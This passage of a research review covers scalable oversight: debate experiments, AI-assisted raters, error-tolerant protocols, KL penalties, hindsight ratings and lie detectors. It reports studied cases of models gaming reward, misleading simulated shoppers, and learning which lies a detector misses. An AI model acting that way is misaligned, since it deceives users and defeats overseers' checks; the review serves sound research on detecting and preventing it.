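Finally, people have to learn faster than developers retrain the system. Suppose a model has learned to write a new kind of convincing wrong answer, and that such answers make up 5% of the outputs that raters approve. If experts recheck 20 approved outputs a day, they find about one example a day. The figures below are also invented, but reasonable for a medium-sized project.

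| Who adapts | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Experts collect five examples and notice the pattern | 5 days |
| Raters | Trainers prepare exercises with corrections | 7 days |
| Raters | All raters complete the exercises | 14 days |
| System | Twenty raters make 9,600 new comparisons, one a minute each | 1 day |
| System | The reward model and the policy train on them | 12 hours |

The raters take 26 days to adapt and the system takes a day and a half. If the system can always find another exploit, some exploit will work for 26 of every 27.5 days, or about 95% of the time. If the developer retrains the system only every 90 days, this falls to 29%. The system could also complete 52 twelve-hour training runs while the raters are learning. Without new comparisons, though, those runs can only find weaknesses that the old ratings already reveal.

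The supply of exploits might run out, which would favor the raters, but they would still need to remember what they had learned. If each exploit requires a 15-minute refresher every month, a rater would spend two and a half hours a month on refreshers for ten exploits and 50 hours for 200.

None of this learning helps if an evaluator first encounters an exploit while making an irreversible decision. Suppose she has a 50% chance of accepting an exploit the first time she sees it, and being corrected after each encounter halves that chance. Over 100 encounters, she would make about one mistake on average, an error rate of 1%. But if her first encounter comes when she is deciding whether to release a system that can't be recalled, her chance of error is 50%. Drills could safely expose her to the exploit beforehand, but only if someone has already found it.

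## Experiments on evaluators who are given help

Suppose an evaluator approves the summary of the bridge report but rejects it once someone shows her page 31. Her mistake came from missing information, which developers can supply. If she still approved it after all the help anyone could give, her mistake would look more like the fixed flaw that the strong claim describes. Researchers have tried several kinds of help, including debates between opposing experts, AI fact-checkers and models that write critiques.

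### Debates about short stories

In a debate, two experts argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Ideally, each expert exposes the other's false claims. Most experiments with humans have used two-option questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Few judges could guess the answers in advance. As in Wen and colleagues' reading task, readers with no time limit had established the right answers.

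In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The workers answered some questions with only the story, some with added quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, and some with both the quotations and a short argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The same team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment, again without any benefit.

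In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges couldn't read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judges short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser.

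The table gives the share of questions that human judges answered correctly.

| Experiment | What judges saw of the story | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it for 90 seconds, plus quotations | 72–74% | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | All of it for 5 minutes, plus quotations | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
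| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Quotations only | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The first row gives ranges because accuracy varied with how the researchers chose the wrong answer. The figures of about 50% come from judges' own estimates, made before the arguments began.

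Debate helped only when judges had no other access to the story, so part of its benefit must come from the quotations. But the amount of evidence can't explain all of the benefit. Human advisers quoted slightly more text per round than the two human debaters combined, and their sessions ran longer, yet judges did 10 points worse with them. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a human adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. An opponent would have had a strong incentive to present that evidence. Debate is therefore a promising remedy for selective omission, as in the one-sided case for the bypass.

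In 2023, GPT-4 fooled judges in only 13% of the sessions in which it recommended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human advisers. This may be why debate had no advantage when GPT-4 played both roles.

### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Khan and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to make their debaters more persuasive. In the human experiment, a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had no access to the story, picked the one it rated most convincing. This adds at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence per argument, or 5.5 over three rounds.

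Across 20 debaters of different strengths, model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, even though the debater with the wrong answer was also trying to win. Accuracy depends on the gap between the two sides' ratings, which the researchers measured on a scale like Chatbot Arena's. The gap grew with persuasiveness because ratings rose more for the side with the right answer. The strongest model judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for that side.

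The quotations probably explain why. Software marked the quotations that exactly matched the story, and the judges were told to trust only those. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones. A story usually contains better evidence for the true answer, so there were more convincing arguments to find for that answer.

With a single adviser, the same kind of search made model judges less accurate. Advisers defending wrong answers gained the most, since no opponent was there to quote the passages they left out. So optimizing against a judge can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether an equally optimized opponent is present.

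The evidence that this holds for people is weaker. Human judges did worse with two less persuasive debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but they answered different questions in the two cases. Their results with those two debaters were also very similar, even though model judges had rated the two far apart in persuasiveness, so model ratings are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

Much of the benefit may also disappear when judges can't check quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate with quotations and no arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side. The test used debaters of only one strength, so it can't show whether more persuasive debaters still improve accuracy without quotations. No people took part in the test, but in a survey, 81% of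 the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. For a safety argument about an unfamiliar AI system, there may be no comparable text that software can search to check claims.

AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes two other ways that dishonest debaters won with wrong answers in OpenAI's earlier experiments, where people debated each other. They used ambiguous language, or they made complicated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Cross-examination seemed to help against ambiguity, but later human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, didn't use it. Some newer debate protocols are designed to tolerate judges' errors.

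When Khan and colleagues combined six human verdicts on each question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to as much as 98%. This counts against the idea that these debates contained universal exploits, since a panel of judges does little to stop those. The gain could come from differences between judges or from differences between debates on the same question.

### What evaluators already know

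People working with an AI system sometimes do better than either does alone, as Bowman and colleagues (2022) found on a general knowledge test. This might indicate that people are catching the system's mistakes, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the study's records and suggests a simpler explanation.

People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. If questioning the model closely had been what helped them, longer conversations should have gone better. This doesn't prove that questioning was useless, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern fits a strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's.

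A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 65% of four-option questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20% and guesses the rest. The person alone scores 40%. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't, they score 72% together. The gain over the model disappears once the model gets right every question the person knows.

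Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. People who also saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

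In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

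Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The research helped somewhat, since participants moved less toward GPT-4's wrong answers than toward its right ones. But even with 20 minutes, far longer than Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators, participants did no better than if they had simply deferred to GPT-4. Expertise probably would have helped them do better, since experts had checked the correct answers. The result therefore points to a lack of knowledge more than to a flaw that no help could fix.

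The advisers in the debate experiments defended the wrong answer half the time, which made them an easy baseline to beat. A good model is right much more often than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who only heard a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen.

Prior knowledge gives people some protection from false arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued equally well for true and false answers when people had little confidence in their own view. False arguments did relatively worse against people who were already confident in the true answer. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong.

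Debate may still help people who start with firm beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19, with judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, though those who accepted the consensus benefited more.

All these experiments score only the verdict, so a judge who rejects a faulty proof for a bad reason still counts as correct. That success may not carry over to harder problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, contains material for a stricter test. It has solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, mostly with experts' notes on the actual errors. Some items are arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The researchers have tested language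 models on this material, and it could be used to test human evaluators too.

### Assistants that raters trust too much

Google DeepMind has studied help with a more routine task, fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own it was right 87.7% of the time, while people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using human judgments for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

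The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. When raters saw the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

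In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that average accuracy can hide over-reliance on an assistant. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of outputs. On those, it raises raters' accuracy from 75% to 90%, but on the rest it lowers their accuracy from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy rises from 73.5% to 84%, so the assistant looks useful. Now suppose a system trains on the assisted raters' approval and learns to produce outputs that the assistant gets wrong half the time. The assisted raters' accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 67.5% for raters with no assistant. The assistant reduces overall accuracy only after training has changed the mix of outputs.

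Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer every time, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used models that write critiques instead of verdicts. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers had known errors to look for. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code and noted whether each was thorough and whether it described bugs that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues call the results mixed because the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

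### Which systems searched for the judge's errors

To test whether optimization finds evaluators' errors, an experiment must include a search for outputs that would persuade the evaluators. Most of these experiments included little or no such search.

| Experiment | Judges | Pressure to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Writers earned bonuses when judges chose their answer |
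| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | Debaters competed on a leaderboard |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | Instructions only |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | Best of 16 arguments, picked by a model standing in for the judge |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | People | None, only GPT-4's ordinary mistakes |
| Jain and colleagues | People | None, only ordinary mistakes |

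The experiment by Khan and colleagues is the only one of these in which people judged a system optimized against a judge. The optimization was light and used a model's preferences, so any exploit also had to transfer from the model to people.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applied more pressure by training the debaters to win, but the judge was a language model rather than a person. On harder questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate, 56.7% with one adviser, and 62.0% with two advisers who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easier questions, accuracy was 82.2% with the two advisers and 82.5% with debate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing a case for each side rather than from the exchange between them.

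More recent models show a similar pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. In three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It barely changed how often the judge rejected right answers. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

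In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and didn't help the judge. Those judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critic, and tended to summarize its claims instead of testing them. Raters who rely too much on a fact-checker's verdict make a similar mistake. But no people judged these debates, and the researchers didn't train any model to exploit the judge.

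Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest side may have a winning strategy that their debaters never found. They argue that to find out, researchers will have to put much more optimization pressure on debaters, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

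## Ways to leave an optimizer less to exploit

Besides helping evaluators judge better, developers can make evaluators' errors harder to find or less useful to exploit. They can change what evaluators see, which errors the method tolerates, how hard the system optimizes or what the system is rewarded for. Some simple measures have worked poorly. In the experiments with simulated users, safety data and filters often hid the harmful behavior without removing it. A panel of raters also offers little protection from an exploit that fools them all.

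### Showing each person very little

Christiano proposed protecting overseers from attacks by restricting what any one of them can see, because it is hard to mislead someone with an argument only a few words long. Saunders called this low-bandwidth oversight. In his high-bandwidth version, a person gets between fifteen minutes and a day to study whatever the task involves.

Under the low-bandwidth rule, people answer a large question by dividing it up and passing the pieces on, often without reading them. For example, they might have to decide whether a summary of a bridge inspection report leaves out a serious defect, when nobody may read more than two words of either document.

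1. The first person receives the report and the summary as sealed packets, which she can pass on but not open. She asks others to find the defects on each page.
2. On page 31, people who see neighboring words in pairs mark which ones name a part and which describe its condition.
3. Someone sees the words "corroded bearing" and marks them as a serious defect.
4. Others go through the summary two words at a time and find no bearing.
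5. The first person learns that a defect is missing and rejects the summary.

The summary's confident prose has no effect because nobody reads enough of it to be impressed. But suppose page 31 describes only light rust on the bearing, and page 12 says that heavy trucks will soon use the bridge. An engineer who read both pages would see the danger, but here nobody reads both, so the check catches it only if someone planned to compare each defect with the expected traffic.

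Saunders thought the main drawback of splitting a task into pieces was that people have knowledge they use only when they see the whole task, and much of it may be impossible to break up. The AI would then learn to reason from explicit rules that people would have to work out, instead of learning directly from people.

A small set of inputs can be checked in full. Christiano would have been surprised to find an attack among 10⁸ inputs. Testing a person on all of them, at 30 seconds each, would take about 830,000 hours, or some 400 working years. That is expensive but conceivable, and a table of the recorded answers could then replace the person. Saunders used such tables to test the idea of low-bandwidth oversight, reasoning that if an organization made of them couldn't do a task, low-bandwidth oversight couldn't do it either.

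The evidence is thin. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued over what an image showed, breaking a claim such as "it's a cat" into claims about ears, lines and angles until the judge could settle the matter by looking at one pixel. Afterward, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, but nobody had trained the dishonest debater to exploit the judge. Christiano also acknowledged that the method removes only weaknesses that come from the human. If the rules for dividing up the bridge question leave out traffic, every copy of the system has the same gap, and an optimizer could find it.

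### Tolerating some wrong answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a version of debate designed on the assumption that people will get some answers wrong. He starts from a large computation that would settle a question by splitting it into many smaller questions and asking a person each one. This computation is too large to run in full, so two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, pick out the parts that matter. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.

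The protocol assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, where the questions come from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which ones. It then adds a rule in Bob's favor:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. At most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ may fall in this set.
2. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a question in the set, Bob can overwrite that answer with anything he likes.
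3. Alice wins only if her argument still works.

Suppose Alice argues for a false statement by relying on questions that people get wrong. Those questions make up no more than ε of the total, so Bob can replace every wrong answer with the right one, and her argument fails. So if Alice wins against the best possible Bob, her argument must also work when people answer everything correctly.

Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true statement may lose if it has too little support. With 1,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case rests on a single answer, Bob overwrites it and wins. But if she has eleven arguments that are each sufficient alone and use different questions, he can spoil only ten, and she wins with the eleventh. When both debaters have unlimited reasoning power, Alice can win exactly when she has a case that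 survives any ε-fraction of errors.

Bob's set would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same state every time, so his answers stay consistent, and both debaters know what he will do. To check that he doesn't reject too many, the protocol tests him on random questions from μ. If he rejected none of 300, for example, we could be 95% confident that he rejects no more than about 1% overall. But Cliff must have worked out his whole strategy in advance. Real debaters also have limited ability, and Bob can't correct errors he can't recognize.

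Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments. The first was that nobody can measure ε by experiment when there are no known true answers to compare with people's answers, as with many important questions. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would allow a rough estimate of ε if developers also knew μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be lower than people's actual error rate. For example, if reviewers err on 2% of questions but useful arguments fail once ε reaches 0.5%, no setting is both safe and useful.

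Wei Dai's other objection was that all the relevant questions might fall within ε. He imagined replacing the person with a perfect oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, and ε is a share of all programs, the programs that bear on this one are such a tiny fraction that Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her case without the oracle. In his replies, Irving discussed how to choose ε but did not directly answer this objection.

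One response would be to measure ε over the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to people. The relevant questions would then use up more of Bob's allowance. Developers can observe this distribution, as Irving points out, but they would have to assume that people rarely err on questions chosen by two skilled debaters. Measuring ε over ordinary questions is no safer, because debaters might steer toward the small share that people get wrong. A commenter on Irving's post added that a single error rate describes people too simply, since some conditions produce mostly random mistakes while manipulation can produce predictable ones.

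In another discussion, Irving described a case where the assumption looks doubtful. Many organizations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If that optimism affects most judgments in the field, the errors extend beyond a small share of the questions that matter. The protocol is so far a theoretical proposal and has not been tested on human judges.

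### Limiting the search

Developers can also leave evaluators' errors in place and search less hard for them. The usual method is to train the policy to maximize

E[r] − β·KL,

where E[r] is its average score from the reward model, KL measures how far it has moved from the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. If training maximized this exactly, a response that scored Δ points more than the others would become e^(Δ/β) times as likely, relative to them, as it was at the start.

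Suppose an exploit appears in one of every million outputs from the starting model and scores two points more than everything else. With β at 0.1, it would make up about 99.8% of the trained model's outputs. With β at 0.2, its share would be 2.2%, and with β at 0.5, 0.005%. A modest change in β can therefore determine whether the exploit dominates the outputs. But the same figures apply to a rare answer that really is two points better, so raising β suppresses unusually good answers along with exploits.

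Early stopping limits the same distance by ending the training run sooner. It works well if someone can see quality begin to fall, as Gao and colleagues could with their gold model. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers and rewarded them for the shoppers' satisfaction straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily throughout training, while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell steadily and ended below zero. Stopping sooner would have reduced the damage, but a developer who watched only the ratings would have seen no reason to stop.

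Fresh ratings let the search continue, at the cost of more rating time in every round.

### Outcomes instead of impressions

If a computer can check the result, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's impression. A model can be rewarded for writing a program that passes tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training as this approach succeeds. Rewarding true correctness also largely avoided the rise in misleading answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

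The model can still exploit the check. A program that passes weak tests may be wrong, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite cases of models exploiting the reward on coding tasks. Better tests fix this, and improving tests is usually easier than fixing a rater. The greater limitation is that some questions, such as whether a town should build a bypass, have no answer that a program can check.

For decisions whose results appear later, developers can wait and ask people to rate the advice once they know how it turned out. A shopper who rates a chatbot immediately has to guess whether the television she bought will suit her, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues compare

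- the foresight value, E[U(s)] with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation, and
- the hindsight value, E[U(s)] with s drawn from a separate model of the world.

Here s is the state of the world and U(s) is how well things turn out for the person. A chatbot can raise the person's estimate of U(s) by making them too hopeful. It can't raise the world model's estimate that way if the model doesn't take the conversation as input.

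Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated them, using a language model with 70 billion parameters for the shopper, the evaluator and the world. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting what it tells the user, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. But what the chatbot says does affect the shopper's choice, so it might still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

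In each shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers gave a decision a value of 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the shopper's requirement. If it did, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

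Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who rated them immediately and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

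People's first ratings barely distinguished a chatbot that harmed them from one that helped them. This is good evidence that hindsight can expose errors people make on the spot, at least when the outcome is quick and clear. But the study used only ten scenarios, and the ratings used in training came from a language model. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, as the booking chatbot learned to do with simulated users.

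Asking people to rate a system in hindsight also works less well if the system changes what they want. If a feed converted a man to conspiracy theories, he would rate it highly afterward, so using his later rating would reward the conversion.

### Lie detectors and how models evade them

A language model may internally represent a statement as false even when a rater can't tell. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether developers can use this to direct scarce expert attention. Their method has four steps:

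1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. A simple classifier, the lie detector, learns to tell them apart from the model's internal activity.
3. The detector checks the rest of the training data. Experts review any response it flags, and cheaper labelers judge the others.
4. The developers train a reward model on the resulting preferences and train the policy against it.

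The labelers were simulated by a fixed rule that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to the truth and −1 to a lie it caught. When these scores were converted to probabilities, the labelers preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time. On average, then, they would favor the truth if the detector caught just 38% of lies.

That average was a poor guide to what the model would learn. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, reinforcement learning produced a policy that lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test questions. Nearly all of its answers scored too low for the detector to flag, so the policy had evidently learned which kinds of lie the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the resulting policy lied in only 8% of its answers.

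Letting the model search for responses made much of the difference. When Cundy and Gleave trained a model on a fixed set of responses instead of letting it try out its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. It learned roughly how often labelers preferred lies but seemed largely unable to work out which lies would go undetected.

The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, β, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the lie rate approached zero as β rose. At a β of 0.001, the lies all followed the same cautious template about what "initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β, so this protection may not be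 available in the training runs where it is most needed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, even though larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labelers' preference for undetected lies. In most of their comparisons, the starting model's honesty predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preferences did. Keeping a policy close to its starting model is therefore much less useful if that model already lies.

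False alarms are a practical problem. The table gives the share of honest responses each detector flagged when set to catch 90% of lies. MASK and TrueFalseFacts contain other kinds of true and false statements.

| Detector's training data | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not given |

Out of 100,000 honest responses, experts would have to review 300 with the best of these detectors and up to 67,000 with the worst. Another option is to reject every flagged response without review. In the paper's experiments, this worked about as well, even when the detector flagged up to roughly half of honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious in their summary on FAR.AI's website, where they say that the result depends on a low rate of false alarms.

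These experiments show that a model can learn to evade a detector that never scores it directly during training. They are weaker evidence on whether detectors would protect real evaluators. In every example, the conversation contained the facts that exposed the lie, so a monitor that read the text could have caught it. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, such a monitor would have done better than the detector. A detector may also have nothing to find if the model doesn't know that its answer is wrong, as may have happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

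### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Exploits it can block | Tested on people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oversight | Long arguments and persuasive style | Only in an informal game | Misses whatever depends on seeing the whole |
| Irving's protocol | Arguments that rely on a small share of wrong answers | No | Rejects true claims with too little support |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model, or early stopping | Exploits that are rare in the starting model | Mainly with simulated raters | Gives up rare good answers as well |
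| Fresh ratings | Exploits that raters recognize | Mainly with simulated raters | More rating time in every round |
| Checkable outcomes | Persuasion of any kind | Yes, by Wen and colleagues | Works only where a reliable check exists |
| Hindsight ratings | False hopes about results | Yes, by Liang and colleagues | Needs real or simulated outcomes |
| Lie detectors | Falsehoods the model knows are false | No | Expert labels for each kind of task, false alarms and a risk of evasion |

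The one-sided case for the bypass would get past most of these measures. Its sentences are all true, so a lie detector has no false statement to flag. The town may also not learn the full costs for years. A penalty makes such answers less common only if the starting model rarely wrote them. An opponent in a debate could name the missing costs. But Irving's guarantee would not cover the councillor's final decision, because it assumes that people's answers are right or wrong, and there may be no right answer to how much farmland a shorter drive is worth.
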